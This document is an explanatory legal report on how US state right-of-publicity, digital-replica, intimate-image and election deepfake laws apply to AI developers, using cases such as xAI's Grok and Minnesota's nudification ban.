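# How AI developers comply with US state laws on likeness and deepfakes

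## What these laws are and how a developer can respond

In the United States, AI-made imitations of real people are governed mostly by state law. A deepfake is a realistic image, audio clip or video, made or altered by AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. According to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*, state legislators first used the word in bills in 2019. In the first half of 2025, they adopted 64 laws on the subject. The laws protect a person's likeness, meaning the features by which others recognise them, such as face, body or voice. They differ in what they forbid, when they apply and whom they hold liable. A company that offers an image, video or voice generator nationwide can therefore apply the most demanding state's rule to everyone, change the product state by state, or carry on as before.

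Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a woman he knows and asks a generator for a realistic video of her naked. In Texas the user commits an offence, but the offence does not extend to the provider or developer of a publicly accessible AI application. In Arkansas the attorney general may sue the developer if it had no reasonable safeguards. In Minnesota the company that owns or controls the service breaks the law by allowing the user to make the video. A 2024 California law applies only after someone posts the video, and requires social media platforms to give residents a way to report it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compares these statutes, nearly all of which would lead to a different defendant.

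If the request is instead for a video of the woman fully dressed and praising a brand of vitamins, the intimate-image laws no longer apply, and she has to rely on her right to control the commercial use of her face. If she is running for office and the video shows her confessing to a bribe, even Minnesota targets the person who spreads the video rather than the toolmaker. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* describes the state's election law as making it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election if the sharer knew it was fake and meant to hurt a candidate or influence the vote.

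In January 2026, a woman brought a class action in California against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over its chatbot Grok. The ABA Journal reports that she had posted a fully clothed photo of herself, and that she alleges Grok turned it into a picture of her in a revealing bikini. She sued the developer rather than the person who typed the request. Minnesota's ban plainly covers nude edits but might not cover a swimsuit edit like this one, because the enacted text published by the Minnesota Legislature applies to realistic depictions of an "intimate part".

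### Three families of law and four possible targets

Voice and likeness laws grew out of the right of publicity, the state-law right to control the use, mainly commercial, of one's name, voice and likeness. Newer statutes add rules for digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of a real person's voice or appearance, though each state defines the term differently. The law firm Wiley Rein's September 2026 overview, *Is This Real?*, describes states adding both civil and criminal liability for AI content that replicates someone's identity. Intimate-image laws cover sexual or nude depictions that the person did not agree to, and Ballotpedia counted 46 states with some law on sexual deepfakes by January 2026. Election laws, in 28 states at the same date, cover fabricated depictions in political communications. More than half of those laws apply only for a set number of days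 before a vote, and most exempt material that carries a disclosure.

These differences matter to engineers as well as lawyers. A generator can refuse to produce nudity without any information about the user. But a prompt doesn't show whether the person in a photograph has licensed her face to an advertiser, or whether the user will properly label a clip of a senator published ten days before an election. So a company might reasonably follow the strictest state's law on nudity but handle election content quite differently.

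A legislature can place liability on the user who makes the image, the distributor who shares it, the platform that hosts it, or the developer, meaning a company that builds a generative model or offers the tool that runs it. One business can fill several of these roles. Grok posted its pictures directly in the comment threads of X, the social network also owned by Musk, so generation and publication happened in one step. Ding and colleagues distinguish a model from the interface people use to access it, and they read Minnesota's ban as covering interfaces but not models. On that reading, a company that releases a model for others to build on may not be liable in Minnesota, while the owner of a small app running that model faces the full penalty.

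Legislatures have mostly aimed these laws at individuals. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes, from 44 states, and found that only five explicitly target technology actors. California's and New York's apply to social media platforms and websites, so at most three cover the makers of generators. Tennessee's law covers tools "designed for the purpose" of making the prohibited material, a description that fits a dedicated "undressing" app much better than a general image model. Arkansas's law depends on whether someone actually used the technology to make a deepfake, so it might not cover a purpose-built app that nobody had yet used.

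A law that punishes only users may impose no duty on a developer. The state has to prove that a particular person made or shared a particular picture, often with knowledge or intent, and the company whose model generated it did not choose the victim. A developer that changes nothing in such a state is not a violator. However, several statutes criminalise "creating" an intimate deepfake without specifying whether the creator is the user, the model's developer or someone in between.

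Companies and victims disagree about whether the user or the developer is responsible. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI first sued a user in July 2026, accusing a South Carolina man of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, while it was defending suits that blame the company. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), the legal commentator Jess Miers finds it hard to justify liability for a company whose reasonable safeguards a user deliberately got around. The law professor Eric Goldman suggests that courts might end up treating model and user as "some kind of co-creators", a status with no clear precedent. Miers's argument is strong when a user works hard to get around safeguards, but it does little to defend a company whose product complies with a plain request.

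### Telling the responses apart

Under the strictest-standard approach, a developer applies the most demanding state's rule to all users nationwide. Geofencing means changing or withholding a feature based on the user's location, usually inferred from their IP address. Non-compliance means leaving a product unchanged when a law in force requires a change.

Two other situations can be mistaken for one of these responses. A company may ban something everywhere for reasons unrelated to state law, such as pressure from an app store or fear of bad publicity, which will look like following the strictest state's law nationwide. Or it may publish a rule and not enforce it, so its terms of use appear to comply with the law while its product works as if there were no law. Sending the same request from a state with the strict law and from one without it distinguishes some of these cases, but not all.

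| Response | Result in the strict state | Result in a state without the rule | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest standard | Refused | Refused | The limit arrived with the law and tracks its wording |
| Nationwide ban for other reasons | Refused | Refused | The limit predates the law, or followed some other pressure |
| Geofencing | Refused | Allowed | The result changes with location while account and date stay the same |
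| Non-compliance | Allowed | Allowed | The law is in force and covers this developer |
| Rule on paper only | Allowed | Allowed | The company's own terms forbid what the product does |

The last two rows can describe the same product, since having a rule without enforcing it is also non-compliance wherever a law requires results. How serious a single failure is depends on the statute. Arkansas requires reasonable safeguards, and a filter that occasionally fails might still meet that test. Minnesota says an owner must not "allow" a user to nudify an image, which leaves much less room for such failures.

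Grok's history shows how hard it is to tell why a developer tightens its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 X limited the Grok chatbot's image feature to paying subscribers, but Ding and colleagues note that free users could still reach the same model through the Grok website, the mobile app and other parts of X. Testing only the chatbot would therefore have greatly overstated the restriction. In April, NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes. Minnesota passed its ban in May, so any later tightening could be a response to Apple's threat as much as to the ban.

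Timing is a limited clue to whether a company acted because of a law, since one law can have several dates on which a company might reasonably act. xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban five days before it took effect on 1 August 2026. A federal judge declined on 4 September to suspend the ban while the case proceeds, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports.

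### Federal limits on state law

Section 230, which Congress enacted in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a forum post therefore generally has to sue the poster, not the forum. The protection does not cover intellectual property claims, which may matter here because lawyers often class the right of publicity as intellectual property. It also does not cover content that the service helped to create. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), many courts ask whether the service "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. In a housing discrimination case against Roommates.com, a federal appeals court protected the site's open text box, where users described the roommate they wanted, but not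 the search tools that the site had designed to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

Generated pictures fit this scheme badly because the user supplies the request and often the photograph, but the company's model supplies everything new. Supporters of extending Section 230's immunity to generative AI argue that a model only responds to prompts and recombines other people's data, much as a search engine's autocomplete does. Opponents reply that the model composes the output itself. ITIF's *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023) reports that Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, agree with the opponents.

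Courts have only begun to address whether Section 230 covers generated output. In March 2026 a federal judge in California denied Meta Section 230 immunity in *Bouck v. Meta*. Scammers had allegedly used Meta's generative tool to produce investment ads, one of which appeared to show the television investor Kevin O'Leary (Tushnet's blog, *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, 2026). On the same day the judge upheld immunity in a companion case whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had amplified such ads. He later also dismissed *Bouck* under federal securities law (Eric Goldman's blog, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, 2026), so the Section 230 ruling did not decide the outcome. A more direct test may come from a suit by three Tennessee teenagers who allege that Grok turned photos of them into child sexual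 abuse material (Miller, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, 2026). If generated output falls outside Section 230, state laws aimed at developers face one fewer federal obstacle.

The First Amendment is a separate obstacle because it protects images and videos as expression. Courts apply their toughest test, strict scrutiny, to content-based laws, which apply to speech because of its subject or message. The state must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on loudspeaker volume, faces an easier test. Most deepfake laws look content-based, since whether they apply depends on what the image or video shows. In August 2025 a federal judge permanently blocked a California ban on deceptive election deepfakes, having earlier called it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". xAI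 makes a similar argument against Minnesota's nudification law. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* expected such a challenge because the law restricts access to software rather than directly targeting unlawful conduct.

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law. The effect depends on whether Congress sets a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours. If Congress made that rule a floor, Minnesota could still go further and ban the tools. If Congress made it a ceiling for the whole subject, Minnesota's ban would fall, and developers would have no stricter state rule to follow nationwide. Existing federal law can also preempt state law. The California judge who blocked the election ban also held that, for X and the video site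 Rumble, Section 230 preempted a companion law that required large platforms to block or label election deepfakes.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory can explain why a cost-minded company would prefer one rule for the whole country, or when a separate rule for each state would be worth the cost, but it cannot establish what any company did. Published usage policies are better evidence of that. They show what a company tells its users, and archived copies show when the wording changed. However, a policy does not prove that the model follows it, and companies seldom say which law, if any, prompted an edit.

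Comparing a product's behavior directly between states is the best evidence of geofencing, though a difference can also come from a staged rollout, an age check or the type of account. The comparison may miss geofencing if the company relies on billing address and the tester has changed only the internet connection. Product tests show only what a generator produced on one day through one interface. Developers update models often, and a generator may refuse a request once and fulfill it the next time. Testers also have good reason not to request the worst material, so the tests may miss the most serious failures.

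Court rulings establish whether a law binds anyone, but they often settle less than the headlines suggest. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge in the Minnesota case refused an injunction mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. Lawsuits can uncover internal documents that no outside test would reach, but a complaint gives only one side's account, and most suits target a few notorious products. What a successful suit shows also depends on its legal theory. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that two Democratic state attorneys general sued Musk's companies over Grok in November 2026, arguing that the companies had harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards. A win on that ground would provide a good deal of evidence about Grok's safeguards but very little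 about whether xAI had adjusted its product to any state's deepfake law.

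## Voice and likeness statutes

The right of publicity began as a rule about advertising, and in many states it still mainly covers advertising. California's version, as shown in a bill tracker's copy of the latest amendment (GovBuddy, *SB 1111*, 2026), makes a person liable for knowingly using someone else's name, voice, photograph or likeness on merchandise, or to sell something, without consent. The victim can recover the greater of $750 or actual damages, plus the profits. News reports, sports broadcasts and political campaigns need no consent. Illinois has a similar rule but requires written consent. Tennessee's 1984 statute also focused on advertising, merchandise and fundraising. Federal courts limited it to those uses and excluded performances, websites and creative works, according to the Right of Publicity Roadmap, a legal reference site.

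Rules against using a person's likeness to sell or advertise work well when a company puts someone's photograph on a cereal box without permission, but they fit badly when a fan makes a song with an AI copy of a singer's voice and posts it for free, because the fan has not sold or advertised anything.

States also differ on how long the right lasts after death. MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026) reports that where the right survives death, it lasts from 10 to 100 years. California allows 70 years and Illinois 50. New York allows 40, but only for people who were domiciled there when they died. In Tennessee, the right lasts ten years and then continues until someone proves two years without commercial use. Keeping a recording on sale counts as use, so the right could last indefinitely for a singer whose albums stay in print.

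### Laws written for AI copies

At least seven states have written or amended likeness laws to address AI copies: California, Illinois, Montana, New York, Tennessee, Utah and Washington. There may be more, because no published list seems complete. WashU Law's *Intellectual Property*, a table of such statutes, omits Tennessee, Utah and Washington. It includes an Arkansas statute, which is not counted here because its title concerns who owns trained models and generated content. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill, would create a nationwide likeness right.

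The table covers the main replica provisions in six of the seven states.

| State and law | What counts as an imitation | What the law forbids | Award | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | A sound readily identifiable as one person's voice, real or simulated | Making a person's voice or likeness public, or distributing certain tools, knowing that the person did not agree | Civil suit; the Act sets no minimum | 1 July 2024 |
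| California, for the dead (AB 1836) | A highly realistic, readily identifiable electronic voice or likeness | Producing, distributing or making available a replica in a film or recording without the rights holders' consent | $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater | 1 January 2025 |
| California, for the living (SB 1111) | The same | Knowing use on goods or in advertising without consent | $750 or actual damages, whichever is greater, plus profits | 1 January 2027 |
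| Illinois (HB 4875) | An electronic voice or likeness, in a recording or audiovisual work, that a reasonable person would take for the real one | Distributing it to the public with actual knowledge that it is unauthorised, or knowingly helping someone do so | Civil suit; the amendment adds no fixed sum | 1 January 2025 |
| New York, for dead performers (section 50-f) | A highly realistic, readily identifiable electronic voice or likeness | Knowing use in a film, recording or live musical performance without the rights holders' consent | $2,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater, plus profits | Current text since December 2025 |
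| Montana (HB 513) | A digital depiction of a resident's voice or appearance | Making it public for commercial use, knowing that the person did not agree | Actual damages plus profits | 1 January 2026 |
| Washington (SSB 5886) | A digitally made or altered image or recording indistinguishable from a genuine one | Using it without consent | Up to $3,000, actual damages and profits, plus compensation for distress | June 2026 |

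Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act kept the old advertising rule and added two new grounds for a lawsuit. The first covers anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person did not authorise it. It applies even if nothing is sold, so it covers a free song that a fan makes with an artist's voice. The second, which matters most to developers, covers people who distribute tools for making likenesses. As in Illinois, a record company with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf.

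The definition of "voice" in AGORA's *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)* (2024), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, covers an imitation if listeners can identify whose voice it is, even if it isn't realistic. An obviously fake imitation of a singer could therefore count as the singer's voice in Tennessee. The same clip would not be a digital replica in Illinois, where a reasonable person has to believe it is the real voice.

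The Illinois definition also requires a digital replica to be part of a sound recording or an audiovisual work, so a faked still photograph probably falls outside the new rule. The older ban on commercial use would still apply if someone put the picture in an advertisement. California and New York both list images in their definitions.

The Tennessee and Illinois laws and the two laws covering dead people have exceptions for news, commentary, criticism, satire and parody. Most also allow biographical portrayals, but in Tennessee, Illinois and California that exception does not apply if the work creates a false impression that the recording is authentic. Illinois exempts parody outright, while Tennessee exempts it only to the extent that the First Amendment protects it, which gives parodists little protection beyond what the Constitution already provides.

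Montana's legislature narrowed its likeness bill before passing it. The marked-up draft in the Montana Legislature's *Montana 2025 HB513 Enrolled* (2025) includes an award of $50,000 per violation and a clause covering anyone who knowingly facilitated a violation. The final text, the Montana Legislature's *HB 513* (2025), omits both and requires "actual and specific knowledge" that the depiction is digital and unauthorised. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Act establishing property rights over name, voice, and visual likeness* (2025), the right belongs only to Montana residents and people domiciled there at death.

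Washington took the opposite approach. *Washington State Enacts Broad Deepfake Personality Rights Law*, by the New York law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, stresses that the 2026 amendment protects everyone, regardless of fame, home state or commercial value. Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026) adds that victims of a forged likeness can also claim for mental suffering and humiliation. This matters to ordinary people whose likenesses have no market value and who could prove little financial loss.

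### Contracts, the dead and invented performers

California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, limits when a performer's contractual consent to a digital replica is enforceable. It covers agreements for personal or professional services. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 927*, a replica clause is unenforceable if all three of these conditions are met: it lets a digital replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose agreement addresses them. Either a specific description or a lawyer's negotiation of the rights can therefore be enough to keep the clause enforceable.

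Under AB 2602, the company loses its permission but pays no fine. That loss could be serious for a voice company that built a stock voice from an actor's studio sessions under a loosely worded contract. Voice actors have already sued AI companies over the use of their recordings. Illinois adopted a similar contract rule in August 2024 (LegiScan, *IL HB4762*, 2024), and New York has had a statute on replica contracts since January 2025.

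The California Legislature's *AB-1836 Use of likeness* (2024) makes a person liable for producing or distributing a dead person's replica in an expressive work without consent. The clause does not require that the person knew, so on its face it imposes strict liability, meaning liability regardless of what the defendant knew or intended. Suppose an AI music service generates a song in a voice that listeners recognise as that of a singer who died in 1990, and nobody at the company has ever heard of her. In California the company could owe her heirs $10,000. New York's section 50-f would not make the company liable for the replica, because it requires the user to know that the voice is a replica and that the rights holder did not authorise it.

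Both laws have limits that could weaken such a claim. The heirs cannot recover for uses before they registered with the state. Both laws also end with a clause restricting "acts giving rise to liability" to uses on products or in advertising. The clause fits the old right of publicity, and neither legislature changed it when extending protection to films and songs. A defendant could argue that the clause cancels much of that extension, though a court might hesitate to let it defeat a new right created by the same statute.

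SB 1111, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, fills the gap for living Californians by stating that a voice or likeness includes a digital replica. The legislature describes this as a clarification in its summary, so one could argue that the old text already covered AI copies. The law also extends the state's criminal bans on false impersonation to replicas used with intent to impersonate someone. Its civil rule still covers only goods and advertising, so it does not apply to a free, plainly labelled AI cover song that imitates a living singer.

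Under the New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025), an advertiser who knows that an ad contains a "synthetic performer" must disclose it conspicuously. A synthetic performer is by definition not recognisable as any real person. If the performer in an ad is recognisable as a real person, that person has a publicity claim. The penalty for failing to disclose a synthetic performer is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes the disclosure rule, which took effect in June 2026, as the companion to the state's amended law on dead performers.

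California passed its own version in September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026) shows how it departs from New York's:

- It covers audio, so it applies to a synthetic voice in a podcast ad. New York exempts audio advertisements.
- It applies only if the performer appears "prominently", for example by demonstrating the product or reading the script. New York has no such threshold.
- It does not require the advertiser to know that the performer is synthetic.
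- Broadcasters and platforms must withdraw an ad after receiving a court order against it. New York exempts them entirely.
- Violations fall under the state's false advertising and unfair competition laws, with no separate schedule of fines.

Both laws exempt trailers and other promotions for films and games, as long as they use the performer the same way the work does, and both exempt AI translation of a human performer. TechNet (2026), a technology trade association, objected to the loss of the audio exemption, arguing that a spoken disclosure uses up scarce airtime in the medium where the concern about synthetic performers is weakest. That argument has some force for a ten-second radio spot but less for a long podcast endorsement, where a warm, apparently human voice may be most of what persuades the listener.

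Both laws place the duty on the advertiser. The company that supplies the AI actor has no duty under either unless it also makes the ad. California has twice considered likeness bills aimed directly at toolmakers. The California Legislature's *SB 11* would have required anyone offering consumers a replica tool to display a warning about unlawful use, but LegiScan's *CA SB11* (2025) records its veto on 13 October 2025. GovBuddy's *SB 1142*, the proposed Digital Dignity Act, would have imposed "reasonable obligations" on providers of generative tools, but a committee held the bill in May 2026. California did adopt a labelling rule, SB 1000, which according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) removes the threshold of one million monthly users from the state's AI Transparency Act and focuses on disclosures embedded in generated content. Small generators may now have to mark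 their output as AI-made, whether or not it imitates anyone.

### Three products under the tool clauses

Tennessee's tool clause makes a person liable for distributing software or a service if two conditions hold. The tool's "primary purpose or function" must be the production of "a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness", and the distributor must know that the individual did not authorise the release of that likeness. A tool for making lawful likenesses can meet the first condition, because consent is relevant only to what the distributor knows. Summaries tend to merge the two conditions, as though the clause covered tools made for unauthorised copying.

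Utah's 2025 law applies to anyone who knowingly distributes a tool if its "intended primary purpose" is to make or alter content that uses people's identities commercially without their permission, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 271 (Unauthorized Artificial Intelligence Impersonation Amendments)*. The Utah Legislature passed *S.B. 256* in 2026 to add trafficking in "identity-replication tools". Illinois has no clause on tools, but anyone who facilitates another person's release of an unauthorised replica, after learning that the person is infringing, may also be liable.

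A general voice model that reads text aloud in dozens of stock voices falls outside both tool clauses, even if a persistent user can get it to sound like a famous actor, because imitating a particular person is not its main function. Its developer faces more risk from the stock voices. If one is recognisably a real woman's and she never agreed to its use, the company has made her voice available to the public, and Tennessee's publication rule applies as soon as the company knows this.

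A cloning service that asks for consent is a harder case. It exists to reproduce identifiable people's voices, so it might meet Tennessee's first condition. The company could reply that "a particular, identifiable individual" means one chosen in advance, whereas its service copies anyone's voice. The text supports either reading. If the broader one prevails, the company's defence depends on what it knew, so the quality of its consent check matters. If a user uploads a minute of a stranger's podcast and ticks a box saying that he has permission, the company probably doesn't know otherwise, at least until the podcaster complains. If it leaves the clone running after that, it has a legal problem in Tennessee and quite possibly in Illinois. A service that makes each speaker read out a fresh sentence before cloning starts would rarely have this problem. In Utah the service looks safe either way,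 provided that unauthorised copying is not its intended purpose.

An app sold with a menu of named, unlicensed singers meets every element of Tennessee's statute. The developer chose the singers and knows that it has no licence from them. Using their names to sell the app may also violate the older right of publicity in most states that have one, whatever the app generates. Liability in Utah is less certain because the clause refers to commercial purposes, and the developer could argue that its customers make joke songs for their friends. Even if many of those songs are parodies, that may not help the developer in Tennessee, because the Act's exceptions protect uses of a voice, and distributing a tool is arguably not such a use.

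The Tennessee clause also applies to small add-on files that make a general model sing in a particular singer's voice. Hobbyists train these files on the singer's recordings, and large developers do not sell them. Because each file only produces one identifiable person's voice, the clause clearly covers anyone who shares it without that person's permission. It may also cover a website that hosts the file after a complaint, but it probably does not cover the developer of the underlying model.

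### Meeting every state's rule at once

No single state is strictest on everything. Tennessee has the broadest definition of a voice and the clearest liability for toolmakers, and it does not require a commercial purpose. California has the strictest rule on state of mind, though only for replicas of dead people, and the highest minimum damages, at $10,000. Washington protects people regardless of where they live and allows compensation for distress. Illinois requires written consent for commercial uses, and the contract laws favour a specific description of what the replica will do. Clearing a replica of a dead performer requires consent from holders of more than half the rights in California, or at least 51 per cent in New York if the performer left no will. Illinois is more demanding than California on takedowns. A written complaint starts the clock in Illinois for a hosting service that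 wants to keep its immunity, while California's two-day removal deadline applies only after a court order. The strictest standard for advertisements combines New York's coverage of background figures with California's coverage of audio.

The seven states' rules are compatible, because none requires a developer to offer an imitation that another forbids. A company would come close to satisfying all of them if it refused to imitate any real person without verified written consent that described the uses, removed a voice promptly after a complaint, and labelled every synthetic performer in an advertisement, whether seen or heard. Some risk would remain under AB 1836, because eliminating it would require the company to recognise the voice of everyone with commercial value who had died in the previous 70 years.

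The safest nationwide product would block a good deal of lawful speech. Exceptions in California and Illinois cover a documentary maker who wants to recreate a dead president reading his own letters and who tells viewers that the voice is synthetic. Illinois's exceptions also cover a comedian mocking a senator. The product would block both uses because a generator can seldom distinguish them from impersonation.

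Most developers of general tools do not have to go that far. The likeness laws mainly bind the person who publishes the imitation or the advertiser who profits from it, and nearly all of them require knowledge for liability. A company that has not changed its general voice model since 2024 may therefore be complying in every state, with California's protection of dead performers as the main exception. This makes an unchanged product weak evidence that a developer is ignoring these laws. It would be much stronger evidence against the seller of the singers app, or against a cloning service that keeps a voice online after the person it belongs to has objected.

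## Intimate-image and election deepfake statutes

Almost every state now has a deepfake law. Ryan (2026) reports in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* that 87 per cent of the laws date from 2024 or later. The table uses Ballotpedia's counts, the earliest from its *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025).

| Date | States with a law on sexual deepfakes | States with a law on election deepfakes |
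|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 32 | 21 |
| July 2025 | 45 | 28 |
| January 2026 | 46 | 28 |
| July 2026 | 48 | 33 |

The five states that most recently adopted election deepfake laws all did so in the run-up to the 2026 midterms. According to the *Tracker* of election bills kept by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, Maine, Tennessee and Vermont adopted theirs in March, Maryland in May and Louisiana in June.

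Other trackers counted 31 states with election deepfake laws that same summer, and the difference comes mostly from laws that are no longer in force. Public Citizen lists enacted bills in 33 states, but the Massachusetts law expired in February 2025 and a court struck down Hawaii's, which leaves 31. California stays on the list because courts have blocked only some of its election laws. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also counts 31, but it includes laws that courts have put on hold, so its 31 states may not be the same ones.

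The totals for sexual deepfakes differ because trackers count different kinds of law. Ballotpedia counts 48 states, including some that protect only children, while 36 protect both children and adults. (Its January 2026 page gave 18 for the second figure, apparently by mistake, since it had counted 33 six months earlier.) MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) reports that "over half" of states criminalise explicit deepfakes, which excludes laws that allow only civil suits, such as California's 2019 law. Ballotpedia also leaves out bills introduced before 2019, although states have banned computer-generated sexual images of children since the 1990s. Its total therefore overstates how many states protect adults and probably understates how many protect children.

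These totals don't show how many states regulate the companies that make generators. Of the 64 deepfake laws that states adopted in the first half of 2025, Ballotpedia tagged 42 as dealing with sexual material and nine as regulating technology companies. The technology company category includes the platforms where people post deepfakes.

### Making an image and sharing it

Virginia passed the first sexual deepfake law in 2019 by adding fabricated images to its "revenge porn" statute. Many states have done the same, though Louisiana wrote separate laws, according to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*. Revenge porn laws mostly punish distribution, because the victim often agreed to the original picture but not to sharing it. That approach fits AI images less well, because the victim did not agree to the image's creation either.

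States differ on whether creating an intimate deepfake is enough for liability. Texas's SB 441, passed in 2025, makes it an offence to create one without consent. California's civil statute covers a person who creates the material and intentionally discloses it, so someone who makes a deepfake but never shares it is not liable under that section. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act also punishes distribution but not creation.

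Whether a state punishes creating an intimate deepfake or only sharing it affects developers even where the law doesn't mention them. If only sharing is punished, a generator can produce the picture without anyone having broken the intimate-image law yet. Where creation is an offense, the user commits it while using the company's product, so it is natural to ask what the company did to prevent it. That question doesn't arise in Texas, because the law exempts developers.

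States have less room to vary on sexual images of children, because federal law already forbids making or distributing most realistic AI versions. Arizona's law requires the image to show an actual minor, while Texas's SB 20 also covers invented children, which may raise a free-speech problem under a 2002 Supreme Court decision, according to WashU Law. The difference hardly matters to developers, because no sensible company would build a generator that blocks sexual images of real children but allows those of invented ones.

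### Tools, operators and suppliers

A smaller group of laws applies to more than individual users. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) compare three of them in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* and find that Texas's law focuses on the maker's intent, Tennessee's on the tool's design, and Minnesota's nudification ban on what the service does.

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or distribute an AI system "with the sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes (Texas Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Protection*, 2025). Very few products meet that test. A general image generator that undresses people on request has many other uses. Even an app advertised for undressing people might fall outside the ban if it also offered a swimsuit try-on, or if its owner could show that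 some customers upload pictures of themselves, since the underlying offence doesn't cover images made with consent.

The Act's enforcement rules narrow it further. Only the attorney general can sue, after 60 days' notice, and the state must drop the matter if the company fixes the problem in that time and documents the changes. A company is not liable for someone else's misuse of its system, and the law presumes that it took reasonable care. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a court considers curable and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it does not, with up to $40,000 for each day a violation continues. The owner of an undressing app could run it until the attorney general's notice arrived, shut it down within 60 days and owe nothing under this Act, if the violation was curable.

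The Act may affect ordinary developers more through the information the state can demand than through lawsuits. Once a consumer files a complaint alleging a violation, the attorney general can demand a description of the system's training data, outputs, known limitations and safeguards. This requires no lawsuit, and the state can do it even if a suit would fail under the "sole intent" test.

Tennessee's HB 769, a criminal law in force since July 2025, does not cover apps made to digitally undress adult women. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 769* (2025), as filed, covers only tools "designed for the purpose" of making material that shows a minor in sexual activity, and the Tennessee Courts (2025) summary of the enacted law also describes an offence involving minors. Public Citizen's *Tracker* of intimate-image bills nonetheless marks the law as protecting "everyone".

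Within that scope, knowingly possessing such a tool is a class E felony, distributing it is a class C felony, and producing it is a class B felony, the most serious of the three. The possession offence could apply to a hobbyist who downloads a specially trained model and never shows anyone the results. To decide what a tool was designed for, a court must consider how the defendant described and advertised it, what instructions came with it, what images the defendant had, and whether the tool has legitimate uses. This test closely resembles the one many states use to decide whether a pipe is drug paraphernalia. It gives the developer of a general image model a strong defence, because nearly all of the model's uses are lawful.

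California's AB 621 (California Legislature, *Deepfake pornography*, 2025), signed in October 2025, reaches furthest along the supply chain and sets separate rules for three groups of defendants.

A "deepfake pornography service" is a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to create digitised sexually explicit material. California treats the operator of such a service as having created and disclosed the images. It also presumes the operator knew that the person shown had not consented, unless the operator produces that person's express written consent. Terms of use that forbid non-consensual images are no defence. "Primary purpose" is much easier for a victim to prove than "sole intent", so a swimsuit feature that might protect an app from liability in Texas would probably not do so in California.

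The law also covers companies that keep such a service running. A victim or public prosecutor can send a supplier evidence that it is serving a deepfake pornography service. If the supplier does not cut off the service within 30 days, the law presumes that it knowingly or recklessly helped. A California Legislature analysis of the bill lists hosting providers, payment processors and promoters. These suppliers are few and easy to find. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudifier websites in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and Google's sign-on system worked on 53. They also note that the largest deepfake pornography site, with over 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a critical service provider dropped it.

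A model developer could also be a supplier. If an undressing app sends its users' photographs to an AI company's paid image service, that company provides "a service that enables the ongoing operation" of the app, and a proper notice would start its 30-day period. But the victim would need to know which company to notify, and Ding and colleagues found that undressing apps say they use generative AI without specifying the model.

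Everyone else falls under a general rule against knowingly facilitating, or recklessly aiding or abetting, the creation and disclosure of these images. This rule could reach the maker of a general-purpose image generator. A company that had read months of reports about its tool digitally undressing strangers, and had changed nothing, would be an obvious target. The victim would still have to show that someone disclosed the image. The company could also invoke a clause that excludes conduct protected by Section 230, though it is still largely unsettled whether Section 230 covers generated images.

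A victim can choose statutory damages of $1,500 to $50,000 for each work, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. Public prosecutors can seek $25,000 per violation without proving that anyone suffered actual harm.

| Law | Who can be liable | What the state or the victim must show |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Developers and distributors of an AI system | Sole intent to produce unlawful sexual images |
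| Tennessee HB 769 | Anyone who makes, distributes or possesses the tool | Knowledge, and a tool designed for sexual images of minors |
| California AB 621: operators | Whoever runs a service mainly for making sexual images | That the service has this purpose; the law presumes knowledge that consent was missing |
| California AB 621: suppliers | Companies that keep such a service running | That the company failed to cut it off within 30 days of receiving evidence |
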